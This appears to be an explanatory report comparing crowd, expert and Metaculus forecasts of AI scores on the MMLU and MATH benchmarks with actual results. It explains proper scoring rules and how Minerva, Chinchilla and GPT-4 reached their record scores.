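# Forecasts of AI scores on exam-style benchmarks, compared with what happened

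## The tests and how a forecast is scored

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, like those on a school, university or professional exam. AI systems get a percentage score, which researchers use to compare them and track progress over the years. These scores are convenient to forecast because each is a single number that anyone can look up on an agreed date. Since 2021, online crowds, professional forecasters, AI researchers and people betting their own money have recorded predictions of how high the scores would go. Many of the dates they forecast for have now passed. Most of the early predictions were far too low, while several later ones were close or too high.

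### MMLU and MATH

Most of the early predictions concern two tests. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students gather its 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. One high-school statistics question is about Jonathan, whose exam score of 80 puts him at the 90th percentile. Everyone then gets five extra points, and the candidate has to say whether Jonathan now stands at the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile. (He stays at the 90th, since nobody has overtaken anybody.)

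Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8% without having experts take the test. They used the accuracy of 95th-percentile candidates on the original exams, around 87% for medical licensing, and made an educated guess where they had no such data. The "expert level" on MMLU charts is therefore a composite of actual and guessed scores for near-top candidates in dozens of fields.

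The AI systems of the time were far below it. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, scored 43.9% after seeing a few sample questions per subject, and its three smaller versions did no better than chance. The best score in the paper was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a smaller system trained on other sets of exam questions. The benchmark's public leaderboard, as it stood in 2022, also lists a fine-tuned GPT-3 (one with extra training for the task) at 53.9%. Every other entry dated before December 2021 scored lower, so 53.9% is the best available figure for mid-2021.

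MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them kept for testing. The system must produce a final answer instead of choosing from options, so guessing scores close to zero. A program checks whether the answer matches the official one, allowing for harmless differences such as 0.5 for 1/2. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the system must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours.

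For a human comparison, the team gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had one hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%). A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%) and made arithmetic errors on the other two. These scores are rough, since each problem was worth five percentage points.

The best AI score in the MATH paper was 6.9%, which was still the record in August 2021. A version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises achieved it. GPT-3, its successor, was over a hundred times larger but got 5.2%. Letting models write out their steps before answering made them less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in accuracy with model size and found that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. GPT-3 had fewer than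 10<sup>12</sup>. They concluded that large gains would probably need new algorithms, so a forecaster who read the paper in 2021 had some reason to expect slow progress.

Scores on MATH and MMLU can't rise much further. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2021) asked how high the record would be by 2025, and it turned out to be 94.8%. On MMLU, even a perfect system would score somewhat below 100% because some entries in the official answer key are wrong.

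### What the forecasters predict

Most of these forecasts are about the state-of-the-art score: the highest credible score that anyone has reported for any AI system by a given date. Such a record can only rise, and one good result from one laboratory is enough to move it, so a forecaster has to think about the front-runner and not about the typical system. The forecaster also has to guess what people will bother to measure. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, mentions several techniques that looked likely to raise MMLU scores but had no effect on the official result, because nobody had formally documented what they did on that test. (Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of both benchmarks, commissioned the 2021 forecasting contest with which this history begins.)

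Resolution is the official settling of a forecasting question under rules fixed in advance. In Steinhardt's contest, a score counted if it appeared in a paper or in a laboratory's official announcement, even if the public could not use the system. Models could write out their working but could not train on the test questions.

Such rules can affect a score as much as a year of progress. The accepted MATH record for 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Steinhardt disqualified a method from the same research that scored about ten points higher, because it had used forbidden training data. Within weeks of the deadline, another group reported 84.3% with a GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. A commenter on Steinhardt's post, apparently a member of the MATH team, argued that this result should not count either, because the original competitions ban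 calculators, the human volunteers had none, and on many problems a short script can try a thousand candidate answers until one fits. The commenter saw no harm in calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them.

Scores that follow a forecasting question's rules may still not be comparable with each other. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complain that developers often produce their MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways, and they built a leaderboard that tests every model with the same standardised prompts. A forecasting question about the highest reported score can count scores produced in different ways, so a difference of a point or two between a forecast and a result may reflect how somebody ran the test.

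Two groups of forecasters come up repeatedly in this report. A superforecaster is a generalist who did well in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on subjects such as geopolitics. A domain expert is a participant chosen for their knowledge of the subject, here AI, whether or not they have made a scored forecast before.

### From a single number to a distribution

A forecaster who predicts a score of 60% has given a best guess but has not said how sure they are. Serious exercises therefore ask for a forecast distribution, which is the probability the forecaster gives each possible score. The median of that distribution is the score the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below.

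The percentile of the outcome is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the true result. A value near 50 means the result was about what the forecaster expected, and 99 means it was far higher than expected. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecast distributions for the record MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th, so the forecast was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU.

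A 90% credible interval is the range that a forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so their 90% intervals contain the result nine times in ten. In Steinhardt's experience, most novices make their intervals too narrow. But a forecaster can be calibrated with intervals too wide to be useful, so a good score also has to reward precision, without encouraging forecasters to claim more precision than their beliefs justify.

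That second condition is easy to break. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the roll of a fair die, where the probability of a six is about 17%. Forecasters who state 17% score 0.72 on average, but they can raise that to 0.80 by stating 5% instead, so the rule rewards them for exaggerating their confidence.

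A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: forecasters do best under it, on average, by stating what they really believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 proposed a penalty for forecasts of yes-or-no events:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always costs 0.25. To see why honesty pays, take a forecaster who believes the true probability is $q$ but states $p$. The penalty this person should expect is

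$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when $p = q$.

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the usual choice is the logarithmic score:

$$\text{logarithmic score} = -\ln p(y)$$

Here $y$ is the actual result and $p(y)$ is the density of the forecast distribution there, meaning roughly how much probability the forecaster placed on each percentage point around that result. Lower is again better, although Metaculus drops the minus sign so that higher is better. The penalty grows without limit as $p(y)$ approaches zero, so the rule heavily penalizes forecasters who treated the actual result as impossible. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Metaculus scores forecasters with the logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score.

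An invented example shows both rules at work. Ada and Ben forecast the best score on some exam next June. Both have a median of 50% and both draw a bell curve around it, but Ada's has a standard deviation of 5 points and Ben's one of 15. The result is 70%. For a bell curve with median $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithmic score comes to

$$\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

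The first term is a penalty for the forecast's width, and the second is a penalty for the result's distance from the median, relative to that width. Ada's penalties are 2.5 + 8.0 = 10.5, and Ben's are 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5. To use the Brier score, the forecast must first be turned into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the result will be 60% or more.

| | Ada (narrow) | Ben (wide) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% credible interval | 42% to 58% | 25% to 75% |
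| Percentile of the outcome | 99.997 | 91 |
| Logarithmic score | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Stated probability of 60% or more | 2.3% | 25% |
| Brier score on that question | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Ada's and Ben's best guesses were both off by 20 points, but Ben's scores are much better. The gap of 6 in the logarithmic score means that Ben had put about 400 times as much probability near the true result. If the result had been exactly 50%, Ada would have had the better score, 2.5 to Ben's 3.6, and Ada's narrower forecast does better whenever the result is within about 8 points of the median. But a narrow forecast loses much more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Metaculus reduces the loss by adding a small, uniform amount of probability to every forecast, which would cut Ada's penalty to about 9.

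The two rules can favour different forecasters. If the result had been 59%, the logarithmic score would have favoured Ben, but the Brier score on the 60% question would have favoured Ada, who had given a yes almost no chance. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that proper rules in general can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently, and recommends always including the logarithmic score.

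Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss one time in ten, so a single miss like Ada's cannot show poor calibration. Metaculus likewise warns its users that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

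## The 2021 forecasting contest and its first results

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants had until the end of September to forecast the state-of-the-art score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date.

Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The other two test computer vision and are not exams, but they help show whether the forecasters' errors were all in the same direction. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures to sort into ten categories, and the contest used an adversarial version, in which an attacker slightly alters each picture to fool the system. Two further questions were about how much computing power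 various countries and organisations would use.

Each of the six questions had a $5,000 prize pool. Of the $30,000 total, $3,000 was for forecasts for 2022 and $12,000 for forecasts for 2025. Hypermind's payment rule was close to a proper scoring rule, so participants could generally expect to earn the most by reporting what they believed. But they were competing for a fixed sum, so they had no reason to help each other, and few explained their thinking on the site. By Steinhardt's count, 60 to 70 people took part.

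### The forecasts

When Steinhardt published the first forecasts in a blog post that August, the record on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters collectively expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt had expected MATH to stay hard for some time and found the 2025 forecast astonishing. Solving more than half the problems would be impressive, Steinhardt wrote, and the forecasts seemed to imply about 80% by 2028. Steinhardt's own range for 2025 might not have included 50%, but Steinhardt assumed the forecasters were right and began to expect faster AI progress over the next four years.

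The crowd predicted fast but regular improvement, with the ratio of right answers to wrong ones close to doubling every year. In August 2021 the best system solved one problem for every 13 or so it missed. The forecasts imply a ratio of about 1 to 7 in 2022, 1 to 4 in 2023, 1 to 2 in 2024 and 1 to 1 in 2025. In percentage points, the improvement seems to accelerate, since the yearly gain grows from about 6 points to 21.

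On MMLU, the crowd expected a score of 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. The record at the time of the forecasts was probably 53.9%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3, although Eli Lifland, a participant who published his forecasts and reasoning, took it to be 49.8%.

Lifland also thought the crowd was too optimistic. MATH looked extremely hard, and Lifland's forecasts were below the crowd's on every question about the speed of progress. Earlier AI forecasts gave no reason to expect that the crowd would greatly underestimate progress. In the summer of 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviewed the AI questions that Metaculus had already resolved and tentatively found that its users had expected slightly more progress than occurred.

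### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

The MATH record in June 2022 was almost as high as the crowd had expected for June 2025. The MMLU record was 4 points above the crowd's forecast for June 2023. Both results were far into the tails of the crowd's distributions for 2022. The two vision results were also some way from the middle of their distributions, but the crowd had given those regions a reasonable amount of probability.

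Two misses out of four is a poor result for 90% intervals, though it would be weak evidence of poor calibration if the misses had been narrow. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four independent questions about 5% of the time, and these questions were not fully independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The size of the MATH miss is harder to attribute to bad luck, since the crowd expected a gain of about 6 points and the actual gain was 43.

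Progress was faster than forecast on the two exam benchmarks and the video benchmark, which measure what AI systems can do. It was slower than forecast on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a system withstands deliberate attack. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were running ahead of safety. The evidence that safety progress was slower than expected is thin, since it comes from one benchmark where the result was less than 4 points below the forecast and within the forecasters' interval.

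The MATH result also depended on a coincidence. Google released Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt was told that nobody had planned this. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Minerva, lists 6.9% as the best previously published score. If Google had waited one more day, the official record might not have changed since the contest opened, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high.

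A later release would only have moved the error to the next round, however, because the crowd had underestimated the pace in either case. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the crowd's forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the record by then was 69.6%. The record on a single date can be a poor measure of progress when few groups are working on a benchmark, since it can stay still for a year and then jump by 40 points in a day.

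### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva began as PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had trained in three sizes, with about 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google's researchers then trained it further on 17.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages containing mathematics and 21 billion from scientific papers, plus a little ordinary text. The usual methods for cleaning web pages tend to destroy formulas, so Lewkowycz and colleagues built their collection to preserve expressions such as $E = mc^2$.

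Minerva received four sample problems with worked solutions before each MATH problem. It then wrote out a solution step by step and ended with a final answer. It had no calculator and could not run programs. In one problem, a line parallel to $y = 4x + 6$ passes through (5, 10), and the question is where it crosses the y-axis. The 62-billion-parameter version wrote that the slope must be 4, set up $y - 10 = 4(x - 5)$, simplified this to $y = 4x - 10$ and put in $x = 0$ to get −10.

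The last ingredient was majority voting. Language models can choose their words partly at random, so a model's solutions to the same problem can vary. The largest Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions usually agree on the final answer, while wrong ones tend to give many different answers. The correct answer can therefore win even if most attempts fail, for example if 20 of the 64 attempts reach it and no wrong answer comes up more than 10 times.

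The scores on MATH for each model size show how much the stages contributed:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, training on technical text added about 25 points and voting added another 17. The table does not separately show the effect of writing out the steps, which voting also relies on because each attempt is a different written solution. Writing out the steps lowered accuracy when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it in 2021.

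Increasing model size alone had done little. PaLM was about three times as large as GPT-3 and solved 8.8% of the problems, less than the crowd had forecast. But the smallest Minerva, with about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, beat that forecast with a single attempt per problem, and with voting it also beat the forecast for 2023. The middle-sized Minerva got 43.4% with about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> parameters, a trillion trillion times fewer than Hendrycks and colleagues had projected would be needed to reach 40%. They were broadly right that large gains would come from changes of method, but forecasting the scores also required knowing how soon somebody would find those changes.

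The forecasters could not draw on the research that Lewkowycz and colleagues credit for majority voting and for prompting models with step-by-step examples, because it dates from 2022, after the contest had closed to new entries. The larger share of the gain came from extra training on specialist text, which was an older idea.

The Google team also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, under the same conditions as Minerva. Without Google's technical training or voting, it solved 19.1% of the MATH problems, 6 points more than the crowd had forecast. The model was already public, but no published score on the full test showed that an existing system could do this well until the Minerva paper appeared.

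A high score on a public test might also come from memory, since some MATH problems and their solutions are on the web. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the 62-billion-parameter model for this. For the 100 problems it had answered correctly with the largest majorities, they searched the mathematical web pages in its training text for similar passages and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. They also reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers in them, and found no clear drop in accuracy. When they excluded every solution that closely resembled the official one, the model's score stayed about the same. These checks cover a small part of the test and a smaller model than the one that set the record, but they all suggest that memorisation does not explain the score.

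The team read a sample of the same model's solutions and estimated that about 8% of those with the right final answer had faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. A score of 50.3% therefore doesn't mean that the model reasoned correctly on 50.3% of the problems, but this hardly affects the comparison with the forecast, because the contest was also about final answers.

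### How Chinchilla reached 67.5%

The crowd's MMLU forecast proved too low much sooner. In December 2021, less than three months after the contest closed to entries, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's sister company DeepMind. Gopher scored 60.0%, while the crowd had forecast 57.1% for June 2022. The paper compares Gopher's score with the crowd's forecast, which it attributes to 77 forecasters.

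Three months later DeepMind raised the record again with a model a quarter of Gopher's size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had asked how a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power should spend it. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. A laboratory with a fixed $C$ can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best balance, the team trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their prediction errors:

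$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting text. $E$ is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little text. Once one of these two terms is small, shrinking it further barely lowers $L$, and the computing power would lower $L$ more if used to shrink the other.

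Laboratories had been using additional computing power mostly to make their models larger. Researchers had earlier recommended that a laboratory with ten times the computing power make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, a little over three. The largest models of the day, including GPT-3 and Gopher, had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, far too few for their size.

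The team tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. It scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and US foreign policy, but did worse than Gopher in four others, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Chinchilla had beaten the contest's forecast for June 2023, fifteen months early.

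Gopher alone would have made the crowd's 2022 forecast about 3 points too low. Chinchilla made the error much larger without using more computing power than Gopher, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted how much computation laboratories would use could still have missed Chinchilla's score. Minerva's gain on MATH came from a different team, which used specialist text and voting. The two large misses therefore had mostly separate causes, which makes it harder to attribute both to one unusual result.

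### Was the contest at fault?

Steinhardt considered several ways the contest, rather than the pace of progress, might explain the errors. The prizes were small, and few people would do days of research for them. The $5,000 for each benchmark came to about $80 per participant, or $20 for each of the four dates. If the six questions divided the first year's $3,000 equally, the MATH forecast for 2022 was worth about $8 to the average participant.

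Steinhardt tried better pay once, and it did not produce a better forecast. He paid Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026. That is half of what the Hypermind crowd could win on MATH over all four years. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be higher than 50.3%, a score Minerva reached four years earlier. The team also expected slower progress than the badly paid crowd, whose median for 2025 was already 52%.

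The Hypermind interface was a more serious problem. It capped the standard deviation of each distribution, at a level that varied by question, and did not let participants draw any shape they liked. Lifland objected in 2021, before any results were in, and advised readers to look mainly at the medians because the published distributions were much narrower than the forecaster's real beliefs. The contest paid for honest distributions, but these limits prevented people from entering them, so it lost some of the information it was set up to collect.

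If the crowd's forecast for MMLU had been a bell curve centered on 57.1%, a standard deviation of a little over 6 points would have put the actual score of 67.5% inside its 90% interval. That is a modest amount of uncertainty for a forecast nearly a year ahead. For MATH, where the median forecast was 12.7%, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 23 points. That curve would put more than a quarter of its probability on scores below zero, so a realistic forecast would have needed a long upper tail instead.

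Lifland's comment on Steinhardt's report of the results fits this calculation. Lifland's notes on the MMLU forecast, written at the time, include the line "Why is the max SD so low???" Lifland thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval. Lifland called the MATH forecast "quite poor" and had not used all the width that Hypermind allowed. With an interface like Metaculus's, where a forecaster can combine several curves, Lifland would probably have put more weight on high MATH scores, but was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above the 95th percentile.

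Samotsvety's forecast supports the same conclusion, since the team entered it in Elicit, a tool that put no limits on the shape of the distribution. The cap on width may explain at least part of the MMLU miss, but it explains little of the MATH miss and cannot explain why both medians were too low.

The remaining factor is the participants' skill. Hypermind's forecasters mostly dealt with subjects such as geopolitics, and the contest was open to anyone. Steinhardt later wrote that they had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough, and wondered whether forecasters from Good Judgment, a rival organisation known for its superforecasters, would have done better.

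The forecasters with the best-documented records did no better. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reports that Lifland's Brier score over 139 questions was about a quarter better than the median of other forecasters, though Lifland concedes that choosing questions on which the crowd seemed wrong inflated the gap a little. Lifland also ranked first overall on INFER, another forecasting site, where Samotsvety was the top team in each of the first two seasons. But Lifland's MATH forecast for 2022 was further from the result than the crowd's.

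These are only two cases, and they are not independent because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so they can't show that skill was useless. But they make it unlikely that a contest with more accomplished generalists would have produced a forecast close to 50.3%, since the accomplished generalists who left a record gave lower forecasts than the crowd.

Forecasters still had some reason to allow for such a leap. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that very few systems had attempted MATH in 2021, so there was little evidence about how hard it would prove to be, and forecasters should have used a wide distribution. There was also a precedent in LAMBADA, a test in which a system has to supply the last word of a passage. The record on that test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH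 by June 2022 more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. Lifland later reviewed the mistakes in more detail.

### Would AI researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have been even further off than the crowd. If so, the forecasters did fairly well by the standards of the time, and knowing the field did not protect against this error. Steinhardt acknowledged that no researchers had registered predictions for the same questions, so the argument depends on indirect evidence.

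In August 2021, Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH benchmark, wrote a blog post describing the crowd's MATH forecasts as bold, but they turned out to be far too cautious. Steinhardt believed that most colleagues expected even slower progress than the crowd did, and some of Steinhardt's students thought the difference was large. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

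The MATH paper's projection shows that its whole team, not only Steinhardt, expected little from simply enlarging the models of the day. But that team had designed the test to be hard and had just watched every system fail it. Nobody asked the researchers at Google who were working on PaLM or on majority voting, and they may have expected much more. A guess about what the median researcher expected, based on one professor's acquaintances, could easily be too high or too low.

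Steinhardt also used the claim to defend the forecasters' competence, arguing that if they had beaten both Steinhardt and the typical researcher, they could not have lacked any obvious expertise. That argument depends on the comparison with researchers, but the documented part of the comparison involves one researcher, who had not given a number for 2022. Steinhardt suggested that researchers who wanted to defend their honour should put their forecasts for the coming year on record.

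## The later rounds of the contest, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, Steinhardt followed his own suggestion to researchers by publishing forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, with the reasoning behind each number. His research group made the forecasts in a one-hour meeting, where they listed factors that might matter, looked up relevant facts, made first estimates and revised them after a discussion.

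### Forecasting by listing improvements

For MATH, the group started from Minerva's score of 50.3% and asked what a laboratory could still improve. The voting step had the most room for improvement. The middle-sized Minerva scored 43.4% by majority vote, but its 256 attempts per problem included a correctly reasoned solution for at least 68% of the problems. A perfect method for picking the right attempt would therefore have added about 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8.

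By the standard of the Chinchilla research, Google had also trained PaLM on too little text for its size. Steinhardt reckoned that fixing this would help about as much as making the model four times larger. The largest Minerva had 8.7 times as many parameters as the middle one and scored 7 points higher. If each doubling in size adds the same number of points, a fourfold increase is worth

$$7 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 8.7} \approx 4.5,$$

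and Steinhardt put the gain at about 4. He expected roughly 5 points from more training on technical text, since Google had used only 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens it had collected. Better prompting for step-by-step answers might add 3 to 5 points, or 10 at a stretch, and a larger model a couple more.

He did not expect all of this to happen within a year. If a large organisation made a serious attempt, his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, which would take the record to 71%. He gave a one-in-four chance of a gain below 14 points and a one-in-five chance of one above 28.

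The group then extrapolated from the past trend. The record had risen by nearly 3 points a month since March 2021, and at that pace it would reach 85% by June 2023. But on other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after a first leap. Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which again gives 71%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the 60% by judgement and could easily have chosen 40% or 80%.

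Steinhardt also considered the chance that a year would pass with no new result on MATH. He counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the probability of a year without one is $e^{-1.7}$, or 18%. He guessed that papers devoted to mathematics appear at a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% probability of a year without one. If the two were independent, the probability of a year with neither would be 6%. He doubled this to 12% because a slow year in one area would probably be slow in the other, and because the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

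The median forecast on Metaculus was 74% at the time, so Steinhardt raised his own median to 73%. He gave a 10% chance of a result below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

For MMLU he relied more on simple arithmetic. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but it got only 54.9% on the 19 scientific and technical subjects out of 57. Minerva got 75.0% on those. A system with Minerva's scores in science and Chinchilla's in everything else would reach

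$$67.5 + (75.0 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} = 74.2\%.$$

Somebody would have to train a new model to get this, because Google owned one of the two systems and DeepMind the other. Steinhardt thought this had a 65% chance of happening within the year.

MMLU scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Steinhardt assumed three quarters of that pace, or 10.8 points in a year, and added this to the hypothetical 74.2% to get 85%. This is defensible, since Minerva's results in science already existed, but combining the two systems would itself have been part of a year's progress, so the sum may count some of the same gain twice. Adding 10.8 points to the official record of 67.5% gives only about 78%. Steinhardt's final median was 82%, with a one-in-four chance of a result below 77% and the same chance of one above 89%.

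### The results for June 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported 86.4% on MMLU. It gave the model five sample questions before each test question and no extra training for the exam. Two months later, another OpenAI team set the MATH record of 69.6%. The table compares both results with the median forecasts.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
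| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | slightly above 82% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's median was 3.4 points too high for MATH and 4.4 points too low for MMLU, which put the results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Metaculus forecasters predicted slightly higher scores than he did on both tests, which made them slightly less accurate on MATH and more accurate on MMLU. Steinhardt judged that they had done slightly better overall, but acknowledged that two results are not many to judge by. He had also adjusted his MATH forecast towards theirs, so the two were not independent.

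Hypermind's users could revise their forecasts until mid-August, so they could have read Steinhardt's reasoning first. In July, he had said that their MMLU median of 72.5% seemed too low because combining existing methods could reach 74.2%. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%. GPT-4's score was 14 points above the Hypermind median and far outside the crowd's distribution, a miss similar to the previous year's.

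The Hypermind crowd forecast the MATH result well. The result was inside its range, which was narrower than Steinhardt's, and a logarithmic score rewards a narrow range that contains the result. But its median was further from the result than Steinhardt's or Metaculus's. Hypermind's forecasts were about ten points lower than Metaculus's on both tests, and the MATH result happened to fall between the two.

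A reader who had taken part in the contest suspected that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI. The same reader recalled that the site plotted the current record beside each question, which may have led uninformed forecasters to lower their forecasts towards it. Another reader asked whether some of the numbers were old forecasts that nobody had updated. Any of these would explain a low median on both tests, and more than one could be true.

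The participant also reported skipping the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Forecasting a record therefore partly means forecasting when a laboratory will announce what its staff already know. Readers disagreed about whether such a person should have taken part. One argued that prediction markets exist to draw out private information, and another argued that people who have promised confidentiality must not trade on what they were told.

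### How GPT-4 reached 69.6% on MATH

The MATH record was a by-product of research on how best to train a reward model, an AI system that grades another's solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) began with the basic version of GPT-4 and trained it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained it briefly on those so that it would put each step on a new line.

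The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Taking the most common answer, as Google had done with Minerva, gave a score of 69.6%. The team compared this with using two kinds of reward model to choose a solution. The first was trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. The second was trained on 800,000 individual steps that people had marked as good, bad or neutral. It estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities together, so a ten-step solution in which every step is rated 95% likely to be correct gets $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Choosing the solution with the highest product raised the score to 78.2%.

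Steinhardt had put this improvement on majority voting at the top of his list. It added about 9 points, close to the 8 he had found easy to imagine. But the contest's rules excluded it, because Lightman and colleagues had trained the reward model on 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems, keeping the other 500 for testing.

The exclusion was correct under a rule that forbade any use of the test set, but there is little reason to think the 78.2% was inflated. The reward model had not trained on the 500 problems that produced the score. The team also tested it on 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, released after OpenAI gathered GPT-4's original training text. It scored 72.9%, against 61.3% for majority voting, a larger advantage than it had on MATH.

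Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of the MATH question, an arrangement he had called "perhaps a bit sketchy". It made little difference in this case, because a result of 78.2% would have been at about the 64th percentile of his published distribution, by interpolation, instead of the 41st, and both are respectable. The choice of result still mattered more than the random selection of test problems, which gives a score near 70% on a 500-problem test a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

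### Which of the listed improvements happened

Afterwards Steinhardt went back to his list and guessed how many points each source had contributed to the new MATH record.

| Source of improvement | Points expected in July 2022 | Points estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, possibly 25 | 0 (excluded by the rules) |
| More technical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better use of written-out steps | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
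| Better balance of model size and text | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not listed | 2 |

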